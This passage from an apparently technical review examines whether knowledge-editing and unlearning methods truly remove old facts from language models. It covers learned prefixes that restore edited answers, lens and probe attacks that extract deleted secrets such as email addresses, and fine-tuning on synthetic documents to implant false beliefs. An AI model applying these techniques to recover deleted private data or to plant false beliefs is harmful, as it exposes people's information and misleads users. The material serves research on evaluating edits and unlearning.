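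Selective reversal adds little evidence of surviving knowledge beyond simple deletion, because its target already comes from a model with the largest parts deleted. Its failures are more informative, because they show that a method can fail to recover answers that the model still retains. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, selective reversal restored the original token on only 5% of the edit prompts, while deleting all of the largest parts restored it on 65%. The 5% therefore reflects a weakness of the method's gates rather than a loss of knowledge.

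### A learned prefix that leaves the weights alone

Baser and colleagues restored old answers without changing the edited model. They trained 16 vectors and placed them before the prompt, where the model processes them like extra tokens. They used the same vectors for every fact, so the vectors couldn't contain a separate hint for each prompt.

They tested GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B with five editors: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and CoME. For each combination, they trained a prefix on 1,000 edited CounterFact facts and tested it on 1,000 others. The training loss was

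L = L_rec + L_pref + 0.1 L_flu + L_dist

Its terms use ℓ(y), the average log-probability per token of an answer y after the prefix and prompt:

- **Recovery**, L_rec = −ℓ(o), rewards the original answer.
- **Preference**, L_pref = −log σ(2ℓ(o) − 2ℓ(o\*) − 0.5), rewards a higher score for the original answer than for the new one. Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
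- **Fluency**, L_flu, penalises changes to the model's predictions on unrelated text.
- **Distillation**, L_dist, pulls the model's next-token probabilities toward those of the unedited model.

Training used the original answers for 1,000 facts and the unedited model's saved outputs, but testing used neither. The saved outputs had little effect on recovery. When Baser and colleagues trained without them on MEMIT edits, recovery changed from 79% to 80% in GPT-2 XL, from 80% to 75.5% in GPT-J and from 84% to 82.5% in Llama-3-8B. The saved outputs mainly limited side effects. In GPT-2 XL, the prefix raised perplexity on ordinary text to 1.7 times its usual value when trained with them, compared with 7.3 times when trained without them.

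The table below shows the percentage of held-out facts for which the top token matched the unedited model's, averaged over the five editors. The last column gives the results that Baser and colleagues reported for Holmov and colleagues' shared weight mask.

| Model | Learned prefix | Text-only prefix | Shared mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.6 | 52.4 | 79.2 |
| GPT-J | 79.2 | 48.4 | 73.2 |
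| Llama-3-8B | 83.4 | 46.2 | 66.8 |
| Average | 80.1 | 49.0 | 73.1 |

Even a single vector restored the original token for 54% to 58% of facts after MEMIT edits. A 16-vector prefix trained on one editor's changes also worked on another's, with average recovery rates between 74% and 83%. The editors' similarity makes this transfer less surprising. All five changed the same layers and used MEMIT's procedure for computing keys and values, differing only in how they turned these into a weight update. Testing the prefix on ROME or MEND edits would show whether it works on other kinds of edits.

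For the text-only version, Baser and colleagues searched for a sequence of 16 ordinary tokens with a similar effect. The search needs access to the model's gradients, but the resulting text works through a normal text interface. Splitting the same text into unusual tokens can also bring back old answers. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found that 38.6% of alternative splits did so across several editing and unlearning methods.

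### What the prefix changes inside the model

Baser and colleagues then measured how the prefix changed a MEMIT edit's contribution at the subject's last token. They defined this contribution as the length of Δk, where Δ is the change to a weight matrix and k is the key that enters it. With the prefix, the contribution summed over the edited layers fell by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama-3-8B.

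Since the weights stayed the same, the fall must come from the keys. Attention carries information from the prefix into the vector at "Tower", so the key reaching the edited matrix no longer matches the one the edit was built for. If the edit's effect on the output shrinks in proportion, only 13% to 36% of it remains. In the earlier invented example, where the model answers "Paris" once an edit drops below 37.5% of its full strength, this would restore the original answer in all three models.

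However, the contribution fell by a similar amount for facts that the prefix failed to recover. Weakening the edit is therefore not enough to restore the original token, and the study doesn't identify what else determines whether it returns.

It is also unclear how much of the fall comes from training the prefix. Yan and colleagues found that unrelated text in front of a prompt can have a similar effect. Repeating the measurement with 16 untrained vectors would show how much an untrained prefix weakens the edit.

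The prefix also reversed the original answer's loss of support in the later layers, which the logit lens had shown. With the prefix, the answer's log-probability rose at about the same depth as in the unedited model and ended higher.

Baser and colleagues also compared the hidden states of edited and unedited models at the last token of the prompt. In the final layer, the cosine similarity was 0.80 in GPT-2 XL, 0.68 in GPT-J and 0.66 in Llama-3-8B. It rose to about 0.99 in all three when both versions received the same prefix, as one would expect if the prefix kept the edit from having much effect.

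But a strong prefix could also make hidden states more alike in general. Measuring the similarity between the hidden states for different facts under the same prefix would test this. If those for the Eiffel Tower and the Hellenic Army also had a similarity of 0.99, the match between edited and unedited models would mean very little.

### Surviving knowledge or better recall?

The most important complication is that the same prefixes also improved fact recall in models that had never been edited, as Baser and colleagues found in another experiment. The table shows the percentage of continuations that another language model judged correct, averaged over prefixes or masks from the five editors.

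| Unedited model | No intervention | Learned prefix | Shared mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| GPT-J | 33.0 | 57.6 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.8 | 72.6 | 51.3 |
| Average | 35.8 | 55.1 | 29.9 |

Part of the gain probably comes from the form of the answers, because the prefix seems to make models more likely to name an answer immediately instead of starting with a phrase such as "the city of". Under a stricter measure, which requires the continuation to begin with the reference answer, the average rose by about 30 percentage points, from 21.1% to 50.9%, compared with 19 points in the table. The rest of the gain could come from facts that the models hold but don't usually produce, or from better guesses.

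This makes the 80% recovery rate harder to interpret. An edit might damage the original fact, and a prefix that improves recall might compensate for the damage. The prefix would then recover a fact that removing the edit's effect alone would not have restored. Unless the model is guessing, some knowledge must remain for the prefix to work, but the recovery rate doesn't show whether that knowledge is as strong as it was before the edit.

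The shared mask restored the original token in 73% of cases on average. It made recall in unedited models slightly worse overall and much worse in GPT-2 XL, so a general improvement in recall can't explain the restored answers.

The recall results may include many recovered tokens that were not correct answers. The unedited models gave a correct answer in only 35.8% of cases, even by the more lenient measure. If Baser and colleagues used the same prompts in both experiments, fewer than half of the tokens in the 80% could have belonged to correct answers, and the rest would have been wrong answers or words such as "the".

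However, the two sets of results are hard to reconcile if the prompts were the same. The prefix trained on MEMIT edits raised the share of unedited Llama-3-8B continuations that began with the reference answer from 29.1% to 71.8%, so it must have changed the start of at least 42.7% of them. If the edited and unedited models behave almost identically with the prefix, as the hidden states suggest, the edited model's top token with the prefix should match the unedited model's top token without it in at most about 57% of cases, but the reported figure is 84%. The two experiments most likely used different facts or prompts. Reporting recovery separately for facts that the unedited model answered correctly would resolve the question.

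A learned prefix could also recover some held-out answers by favouring common ones, without using any knowledge of the subject. CounterFact has 34 relations, so 1,000 training facts provide about 30 examples of each. A prefix trained on these might favour countries that are often correct for citizenship questions, for example. A learned mask, such as that of Holmov and colleagues, could do the same, and theirs did much worse on new relations in LLaMA-3.2. Baser and colleagues didn't report a test on relations missing from the training set.

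The best control would again be a model that never learned the facts but received the same edits. If it produced the original answers 40% of the time with the prefix, correcting for guessing would reduce an 80% recovery rate to about 67%. Deleting the largest parts of a matrix is less open to this objection because it never trains on the original answers. It still needs a guessing baseline, since the repaired model can guess answers from the relation.

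Baser and colleagues caution that recovering the old behaviour doesn't establish that the original knowledge is intact in any particular internal representation. The prefix changes the hidden states, so the states that produce the original answer differ from those the edited model has on an ordinary prompt. A researcher could remove the prefix and compare how easily a lens or probe decodes the original answer for facts the prefix had recovered and for facts it hadn't. Easier decoding for the recovered facts would suggest that the prefix uses information already in the hidden states.

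## Can an edit be made to remove the old answer from inside the model?

ROME and MEMIT score a candidate edit by the model's output, so their objectives don't reward removing the old answer from the intermediate layers. Other editors set a target for the hidden states or for a layer's output. Some of these are designed to make the new answer resemble knowledge from the original training, and others to remove the old answer. An editor could make the new answer resemble original knowledge and still leave the old one readable in the hidden states.

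One practical reason to remove the old answer is that leftover knowledge may make a model easier to attack. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimated how much supposedly unlearned knowledge remained in the representations of models with up to 7 billion parameters, and found that attacks succeeded more often on the models that retained more.

### Making the new answer resemble ordinary knowledge

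*STEAM* first compares edited facts with facts the model already knew. The researchers took 1,000 CounterFact cases in which the model knew the original fact. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to London, for example, they collected other facts whose answer is London, such as the city the River Thames flows through, and kept those the model could complete. They then recorded the hidden state at the last position of each prompt in every layer.

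They plotted these states using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions along which the data varies most. Starting in the middle layers, the states for a fact edited with ROME followed a separate path from those for ordinary London facts. This fits the abrupt rise in the new answer's probability described earlier. The researchers conclude that the edit acts as a shortcut to the new answer.

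The plots are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares one edited prompt with many others that differ in subject and relation. An unedited London fact left out of the reference set might also follow its own path. The researchers also measured how similar GPT-J's hidden states were to the average state for London facts. After the edited layer, similarity in the ROME-edited model was close to that in the unedited model but gradually fell below it. This is odd, because the edited model is about to answer London and the unedited model Paris. The measure may mostly reflect the wording of the prompts.

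STEAM adds a term to the search for the new value vector that pulls the edited fact toward this average:

L_align = average over layers 13 to 17 of [1 − cos(h_l, φ_l)]

Here h_l is the hidden state for the edited fact, and φ_l is the average hidden state for up to 64 ordinary facts that have the new answer. The researchers multiplied this term by 5 and added it to the usual loss. The table shows the percentage of multi-step questions that the edited models answered correctly.

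| Model | ROME | ROME with STEAM | r-ROME | r-ROME with STEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 32.4 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 45.4 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.8 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 47.4 |

Efficacy and locality barely changed. The gains are consistent but modest, and some may be within the noise, since the paper's tests of different settings list the same combination of layers and weight twice for GPT-J, with scores of 37.0 and 35.7.

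The alignment term could remove some of the old answer as a side effect, but it doesn't necessarily do so. If a hidden state has a cosine similarity of s with the London average, a share 1 − s² of its squared length lies in other directions. Even at a similarity of 0.9, that share is 19%, which could easily still encode Paris. The researchers could easily have checked whether Paris remained, since both answers in their chosen cases were single tokens, but they used the lens only to look for the new answer.

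### Editing the components that carry a fact

MCircKE, the method in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, looks for a circuit, a sparse set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that does most of the work on a question. It runs the model on a two-step question, such as one asking for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country, and on the same question about Lionel Messi. Each connection e then gets a score:

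φ(e) ≈ (x_clean − x_corrupt) × average gradient

MCircKE scores each connection by multiplying two quantities. The first is the difference in the signal that the connection carries on the two questions. The second is the gradient, which shows how strongly that signal affects the loss, averaged over five points between the two inputs. In GPT-2 XL, MCircKE keeps the 10,000 connections with the largest scores in absolute value and trains small added matrices only in the components they link. Unlike ROME and MEMIT, it can therefore change attention heads.

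This helped the models use an edited fact. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy on multi-step questions was 49.0%, compared with 12.5% for ROME. In a test on GPT-2 Large, training the circuit gave 67.7%, while training only the MLPs gave 26.0% and training the same number of random connections gave 15.1%.

Because the circuit comes from questions about the original fact, training it might well disrupt the route to the old answer. The lens result mentioned earlier, in which the median rank of the new intermediate entity (such as the new country of citizenship) improved from 1,072 to 34, doesn't show whether it did. (A rank of 34 isn't a failure, since the model should output the head of state, not the country.)

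Such an improvement shows almost nothing about the old entity's rank. If one token moves from 1,072nd place to 34th and all other scores stay the same, each of the 1,038 tokens it passes drops by only one place. Portugal could have been near the top before the edit and stayed there. The accuracy figures don't show whether old answers stayed highly ranked either, because they count only correct new answers. GPT-2 XL still got about half of the multi-step questions wrong, and some of those wrong answers could have been the original ones.

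### Lowering the rank of the old tokens

REVS does target the old answer. Ashuach and colleagues designed it to delete memorised strings such as email addresses, so it doesn't supply a replacement. It treats an MLP's output as a weighted sum of the columns of the MLP's second matrix. At each layer where a token from the memorised string ranks too high, REVS finds the columns that the prompt activates most and edits the ones among them that most strongly promote that token.

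To edit a column n, REVS multiplies it by the output matrix, which gives a score for every token. It replaces the secret token's score with a low value and converts the scores back into a column with the pseudoinverse W_U⁺, the closest available substitute for an inverse. If the new score is c lower than the old one, the result is

n\* = n − c · W_U⁺e_t

where e_t has a one in the secret token's place and zeros elsewhere. REVS therefore moves the column along a single direction for each token. The formula also explains why the method has to repeat this step. GPT-J has 50,400 token scores but only 4,096 entries in a column, so the scores can't all change independently. On average, a token's score falls by only 4,096/50,400 of the requested amount, or about 8%. The scores of related tokens shift too.

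Ashuach and colleagues used three attacks: the strict lens attack described earlier, a version of the Probability Delta attack based on changes in a token's score, and the lens attack on prompts with random characters inserted. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, with the adapted version of MEMIT for comparison. The attack scores measure resistance, so higher scores are again safer. The last column shows the percentage of other memorised secrets that the model could still reproduce.

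| Secrets | Method | Lens | Score changes | Altered prompts | Other secrets kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | None | 0.0 | 96.8 | 92.1 | 100.0 |
| Social security numbers | MEMIT | 30.7 | 97.9 | 98.2 | 22.7 |
| Social security numbers | REVS | 98.9 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 82.2 |
| Email addresses | None | 0.0 | 91.2 | 36.6 | 100.0 |
| Email addresses | MEMIT | 63.6 | 92.1 | 63.0 | 24.8 |
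| Email addresses | REVS | 59.7 | 91.9 | 71.5 | 65.7 |
| Web addresses | None | 0.0 | 91.0 | 36.0 | 100.0 |
| Web addresses | MEMIT | 34.4 | 92.9 | 39.4 | 12.0 |
| Web addresses | REVS | 78.2 | 92.0 | 79.8 | 30.9 |

REVS did very well on the social security numbers, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning. It did less well on email and web addresses that the model had memorised in its original training, and those results are a better guide to how it would do on ordinary facts.

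The attack based on score changes is almost useless as a test, because even the unedited model, which reproduces every secret, had a resistance of at least 91. For REVS in Llama-3-8B, the lens scores are the same as the scores at the output alone, whereas in GPT-J the middle layers revealed more than the output did. Either REVS left less behind in Llama-3-8B, or the plain lens decodes that model's middle layers poorly.

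If an edit lowered the score for "Paris" but left "France" and "Seine" untouched, a probe or a later layer might still be able to infer the city from them, and none of these attacks would reveal the problem.

REVS also needs many edits to work. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two versions of REVS with fewer edits on 634 cases in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. All 634 secrets remained recoverable within 21 outputs. The researchers hadn't retuned REVS for fewer edits, so this is not evidence against the full method.

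### Pushing a layer's output away from its old value

*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor with an explicit term for removing the old answer. If an MLP matrix W produced the output m for a fact before the edit, the edited matrix should produce an output orthogonal to m. The method also pulls the output toward a neutral target, such as the end of the text.

ROME adds a correction to W, but ZeroUnlearn multiplies W by another matrix, D, chosen so that the output of the edited matrix DW has no component along m for any key. In the earlier worked example with two-entry keys, the old output at k\* was (1, 0), so this edit would also set support for the old answer to zero at k′, where ROME's correction had left the old answer ahead.

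This wider reach can make it harder to edit one fact without affecting others that have the same answer. The new output is D(Wk), so it depends on the key k only through the old output, Wk. If the keys for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre had produced identical outputs before the edit, no D could change one without changing the other. Real outputs differ, but those for facts with the same answer probably share some directions.

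Orthogonality also doesn't guarantee that the old answer is gone. Suppose m is (1, 1), where the first entry is support for Paris and the second represents the tower's other attributes. The output (1, −1) is orthogonal to m, but its support for Paris hasn't changed. The pull toward a neutral target makes it unlikely that all of this support would remain, but some of it could.

For large batches, Lin and colleagues use a variant that adds a correction to W and penalises overlap with the old outputs instead of forbidding it. They tested it by editing 1,000 facts at once in the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model still gave the original answer, and its percentage accuracy on similar subjects that the edit should not have changed.

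| Method | CounterFact, edit prompt | CounterFact, paraphrases | CounterFact, similar subjects | zsRE, edit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 33.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 27.7 |
| ZeroUnlearn variant | 0.0 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 25.3 |

Lin and colleagues define the first score as the original answer's average probability. However, every figure they report for the CounterFact edit prompts corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 1,000, so the score probably counts how often the original answer came first. If so, a score of 0.0 means only that the original answer never came first, and it could still have come second every time. The original answer also remained on about a quarter of the paraphrases where the unedited model had given it. On zsRE, the variant removed only about a quarter of the original answers.

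The ZeroUnlearn paper looks inside the model only with PCA plots of one layer's MLP outputs. After ZeroUnlearn, these outputs formed a cluster apart from the original ones, whereas after MEMIT and AlphaEdit they largely overlapped with the originals. This separation was expected because ZeroUnlearn's objective requires it. The plots also leave out the rest of the residual stream, which could still carry the old answer.

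### Damage to related knowledge

STEAM left locality almost unchanged, but it isn't designed to remove anything. The editors designed to remove information all damaged related knowledge. REVS kept fewer than a third of the other web addresses, and the ZeroUnlearn variant cut the model's accuracy on similar subjects by 40%. General benchmarks can miss such damage. After REVS deleted the web addresses, Llama-3-8B scored 62.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 62.2 before. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* checked MCircKE for side effects only on MMLU and a test of common sense, so the small changes in those scores, 0.10 and 0.24 points, are weak evidence about its effect on closely related facts.

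Changing where an edit acts can improve the balance. Guo and colleagues found this when they chose which MLP layers to edit. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, found the same when they edited the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, which ROME and MEMIT leave unchanged. They worked with whole concepts, such as Harry Potter, instead of single facts. Their method, EMBER, splits the embeddings into features that a few tokens share and subtracts the features linked to the concept.

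EMBER was combined with methods that edit MLPs, and each model was then retrained on a few paragraphs about the erased concept. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, accuracy on questions about the concept was 84% before any erasure, and guessing would give 25%. After erasure with an MLP method called RMU, retraining brought accuracy back to 70%. With EMBER added, retraining brought it back to only 47%, and accuracy on similar topics was 3.6 points higher than with RMU alone. The combination that best resisted retraining used a different MLP method, and accuracy on the concept returned to 35%. That combination also lowered accuracy on similar topics from 92% to 76%, so erasing Harry Potter, for example, still affected the model's answers about other fantasy novels.

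In the same study, how successful an erasure looked depended heavily on the test. After an MLP method called CRISP, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 answered 2% of open questions about the concept correctly, down from 52%. It got 33% right when given four options to choose from, and 55% after retraining. Adding EMBER made the erasure look better on multiple choice, which the researchers had tuned it for, but raised accuracy on open questions to 10%. Patil and colleagues' Head Projection defence had a similar weakness.

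### Direct tests of what remains

No editing method published in 2026 that replaces one factual answer with another seems to have been tested directly for the old answer, either with a probe or by reversal. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) comes closest, but it tests edits that suppress a memorised secret. The researchers edited a value matrix, an MLP, both, or the embeddings, then trained the model on the secret until it gave the secret a probability above 90%. This took one to three steps of gradient descent, compared with two for the unedited model. Throughout, a probe scored a perfect 1.000 on the edited model.

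The probe is better evidence here than retraining on the secret, because retraining supplies the answer. The probe is still limited, because the paper is about a general signature of memorisation, and detecting that a model has memorised something is easier than reading what it memorised.

An erased fact can also become more likely again after unrelated edits. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), researchers erased a fact about the Eiffel Tower from the small model Qwen2-0.5B, then erased two other concepts. The fact's negative log-probability rose from 0.05 to 8.91 after the first erasure, then fell to 4.85 after the other two. If the answer is a single token, its probability fell from 95% to about 0.01%, then rose to 0.8%. Some of the original knowledge may have returned, but a model without that knowledge could also give Paris 0.8% because it is a famous city.

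A useful next test would be to apply the reversal methods described earlier to these edits. A single STEAM edit with ROME still makes a rank-one change to one matrix, so deleting the largest parts of that matrix might well undo it. Testing ZeroUnlearn's multiplicative version would be more informative, because every column of its edited matrix is orthogonal to the old output, so deleting parts of the matrix can't bring that direction back. If the original answer returned anyway, it would have to come from other directions in that matrix or from elsewhere in the model.

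## When may one say that an edit changed what the model knows?

"The edit changed what the model knows" can mean at least five things. The table lists these claims and the evidence needed for each, using the example of an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location in the model from Paris to Berlin.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model answers Berlin | Its answer to the edit prompt, preferably in text it generates freely |
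| It answers Berlin whatever the wording | Paraphrases, other languages, and questions that follow other text |
| It reasons from the tower being in Berlin | Tasks that depend on the location without asking for it, and control questions whose answers shouldn't change |
| It represents the new fact as it represents facts it treats as true | A probe trained on other facts that classifies the Berlin statement as true and the Paris statement as false |
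| Nobody can recover Paris | Lenses, probes, rewording, weight reversal and retraining that find Paris no more often than in a model that never learned the fact |

Efficacy and paraphrase scores support only the claims about output and wording. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes these two scores and locality as the traditional tests of an edit, and lists newer benchmarks that use multi-step consequences or natural questions. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "generality" for both paraphrases and questions whose answers logically depend on the edited fact. An editing method could therefore score well on generality by handling paraphrases and still fail the questions that require reasoning, as the multi-step failures described earlier suggest.

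Tests of reasoning need controls because changing one belief can also shift others that should stay the same. In the forum post *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training shifted a 3-billion-parameter model's related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also shifted the control beliefs. An 8-billion-parameter model's control beliefs were more stable, but its related beliefs didn't always move much.

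### How deeply does an edit go?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested both reasoning and representation. They use "belief depth" to mean how far an implanted fact behaves like one from the model's original training. They invented 24 false facts and, for each, wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. Nine were egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, and five were subtle technical falsehoods. The other ten were false accounts of news events, five from before the model's training cutoff and five from after it.

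They implanted each fact in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in three ways:

- **Prompting** put the most convincing of 20 candidate instructions before the conversation, without changing any weights.
- **AlphaEdit** changed the weights, after a language model had split the background into single-sentence edits.
- **Synthetic documents** were the basis for fine-tuning on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that supported the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

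Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model reasoned from this fact, they asked for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models usually applied the implanted facts in such tasks after prompting or training on synthetic documents, but mostly did not after editing with AlphaEdit.

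Only training on synthetic documents produced answers that also persisted when the model was challenged. In one test, the models were told that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. The AlphaEdit model correctly reported that Kansas voters had rejected an amendment on abortion in 2022, while the model trained on synthetic documents repeated the false claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%. A reasoning model trained on synthetic documents also reversed its position partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

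The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is designed for short facts with a clear subject and object. Many of the sentences in this experiment were longer, and the vector at the end of a long subject phrase also carries information about the words before it. Giving AlphaEdit more versions of each sentence didn't reliably help. The synthetic documents, meanwhile, came to about 20 million tokens per fact. The results show that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a complicated story, but they are weaker evidence of how deeply it implants a single triple.

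The experiments with documents also show that a model can learn to state a fact without becoming equally able to reason with it. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Models trained only on paraphrases of the background answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but they were much worse at applying the fact elsewhere.

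### What the truth probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on layer 35 of each edited model to separate true statements from false ones. The training data was 200 statements about real companies, artists, plants and other things. They then tested the probes on pairs of statements, one matching the implanted fact and one matching the original. They counted a pair as a success only if the probe classified the implanted statement as true and the original as false.

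Facts implanted by prompting or synthetic documents usually passed, except for the egregious ones. Slocum and colleagues don't report the same success for AlphaEdit, and say this kind of editing performed poorly across all their tests.

They also ran a stricter test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model, and also tested 20 facts they hadn't implanted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 and checked whether it could tell truth from falsehood on the one left out. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. The exceptions all came from synthetic documents: every event dated after the training data ends, and three of the five dated before then.

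These exceptions are weaker examples of changed knowledge than they sound. The model had no original answer to replace for events after its training data ended. Only three of the facts that contradicted what it had learned passed the stricter test. The plausibility the model assigned to a false fact beforehand also predicted success well, with r² near 0.6 on most behavioural measures.

Failing the stricter test doesn't prove that the model rejects a fact, either. Slocum and colleagues included the implanted true facts so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising implanted material. But the synthetic documents for false facts contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

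A truth probe can't establish that the old answer is gone, as the results for prompting show. A prompt leaves every weight unchanged, so the model still holds all its original knowledge. Yet the standard probe usually classified the original statement as false, and the prompted model often returned to the original answer under scrutiny. If a probe classifies "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as false, this is evidence about how the model currently represents that statement, but it doesn't show whether Paris can still be recovered.

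Training on documents can leave the old knowledge in place too. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text stating it.

### Knowledge that a model stores but can't recall

Unedited models also hold facts that they fail to give when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is by testing separately whether a model encodes a fact and whether it knows it.

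A model encodes a fact, in their sense, if it can supply it in a setting like its training text. They took a passage from Wikipedia, cut it off just before the answer, and asked the model either to continue it or to answer a question about it. Success on either task was enough. To know the fact, the model had to answer four questions without the passage: two phrasings in the original direction and two with subject and object reversed. In symbols, where g(q) is the share of correct answers among the gradable responses to question q,

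encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one encoding task

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions

The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts, with eight responses to each question. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. Letting the models reason first reduced these failures to 11% or 12%. In models built for such reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but didn't know directly, and at most 20% of those they didn't appear to encode.

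Some of this gap is inevitable because the definitions count a fact as encoded after a single success but as not known after a single failure. A passage could also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers. But the large difference in how much reasoning helped is good evidence that many of the missing answers were stored.

An edited model that no longer says Paris could therefore be in the same position as an unedited model that can't recall a rare fact. To check, a researcher could use the encoding test, giving the edited model a passage about the Eiffel Tower that stops just before its first mention of Paris. This would avoid the main problem with Xie and colleagues' Wikipedia prefixes, though the researcher would still need a guessing baseline.

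The same definitions set a high standard for the new answer. Editing a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin usually doesn't change its answers to questions that start from Berlin, so under these definitions it wouldn't "know" the new fact. This standard may be too strict, since unedited models also struggle with reversed questions. On facts it encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, models generally did at least as well in reverse, so they could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

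### Retraining as a test of removal

The claim that nobody can recover the old fact needs a definition of removal. Deeb and Roger define it by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If a procedure removes the date completely, the weights it leaves behind shouldn't differ in any predictable way between these two cases. With Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the procedure, the condition is

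I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the model's knowledge. It is much more demanding than a low efficacy score for the old answer, because information anywhere in the weights would violate it.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with the retraining test described earlier. In their main experiments, they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others. The retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold answers.

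They compare the result with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

The 88% mentioned earlier is the lower bound of this ratio for facts from the original training, among methods that largely preserved the model's other abilities. One of these methods, training the model on false answers, is the closest to a factual edit. The ratio doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 80% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 70.4%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both accuracies would give a rate of about 83%, which is still high.

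The test can also give a negative result. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35% on invented birthdays that the model had learned by fine-tuning. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so guessing could account for much of the apparent recovery.

Deeb and Roger also checked the test on information they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to withhold some of those birthdays. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

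The retraining check is less reassuring for ROME and MEMIT. Deeb and Roger point out that retraining might fail to recover facts if a method hides each one in a separate part of the model. A ROME edit uses a key specific to its subject, so undoing an edit about the Eiffel Tower might do little to undo one about the Louvre. That could be why Guo and colleagues' retraining restored so few CounterFact answers. The success of shared masks and prefixes suggests that edits have something in common, but if retraining failed to restore an answer, that would be weak evidence that the edit had removed anything.

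### Does keeping the old answer count against an edit?

Suppose an edited model answers Berlin, but a probe still finds Paris in its hidden states. One view is that the edit only stopped the model from expressing what it knows, without changing that knowledge. Evidence for this view is that the old answer can come back when the wording changes, or when the model needs the fact partway through a longer question. The opposing view is that a model can keep the old answer and still have revised what it knows, just as a person who learns that a new president has taken office still remembers the previous one.

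The comparison with a person depends on a change in what they believe about the old answer. They used to believe that someone *is* president and now believe that the same person *was* president. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) discusses the classical theory of belief revision, in which an agent that learns something incompatible with its beliefs must give some of them up to stay consistent. The agent can do this and still remember what it used to believe.

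Decoding an answer from a hidden state therefore does not settle the dispute. The state might contain Paris as the tower's current location, its former location, a common mistake, or just a city associated with towers, and the logit lens would show the same token in every case. The dispute depends on whether the model still treats Paris as the tower's location when it answers questions and draws conclusions.

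It is also unclear whether language models have beliefs that can be revised as a person's can. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues list this among 12 open problems, because a model may express the beliefs of different characters in different contexts. Slocum and colleagues found that labelling the synthetic documents as false barely weakened the model's acceptance of the more plausible facts. But when they trained a model on conversations that included an instruction to pretend a fact was true, it didn't keep asserting the fact once the instruction was removed. Training can apparently teach a model to assert a claim in a role without changing its usual answers.

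Whether retention is a defect also depends on why someone made the edit.

### Updating an outdated fact

When a fact changes, the old answer is often worth keeping because it is still correct for questions about the past. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) edited facts that GPT-J could recall, such as who holds a political office. After ROME edits, the model correctly answered 99.99% of questions that gave a date and asked about the new fact, but only 2.41% of those about the old one. For MEMIT, the figures were 99.66% and 2.22%. An old answer may remain in the weights and still be unavailable for the questions where it is correct.

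Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *PRISM Edit*. In Llama-3, they compared hidden states at the end of the subject's name for prompts with an old date and prompts with a new one. In layers 4 to 8, where editors usually make their changes, the cosine similarity was at least 0.97. The edited matrices therefore receive nearly the same key for both dates and add nearly the same vector. This similarity makes it hard to write separate answers for the two dates in those layers. Huang and colleagues call this a geometric limit, which is a little too strong, since two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.97 still differ by about a quarter of that length.

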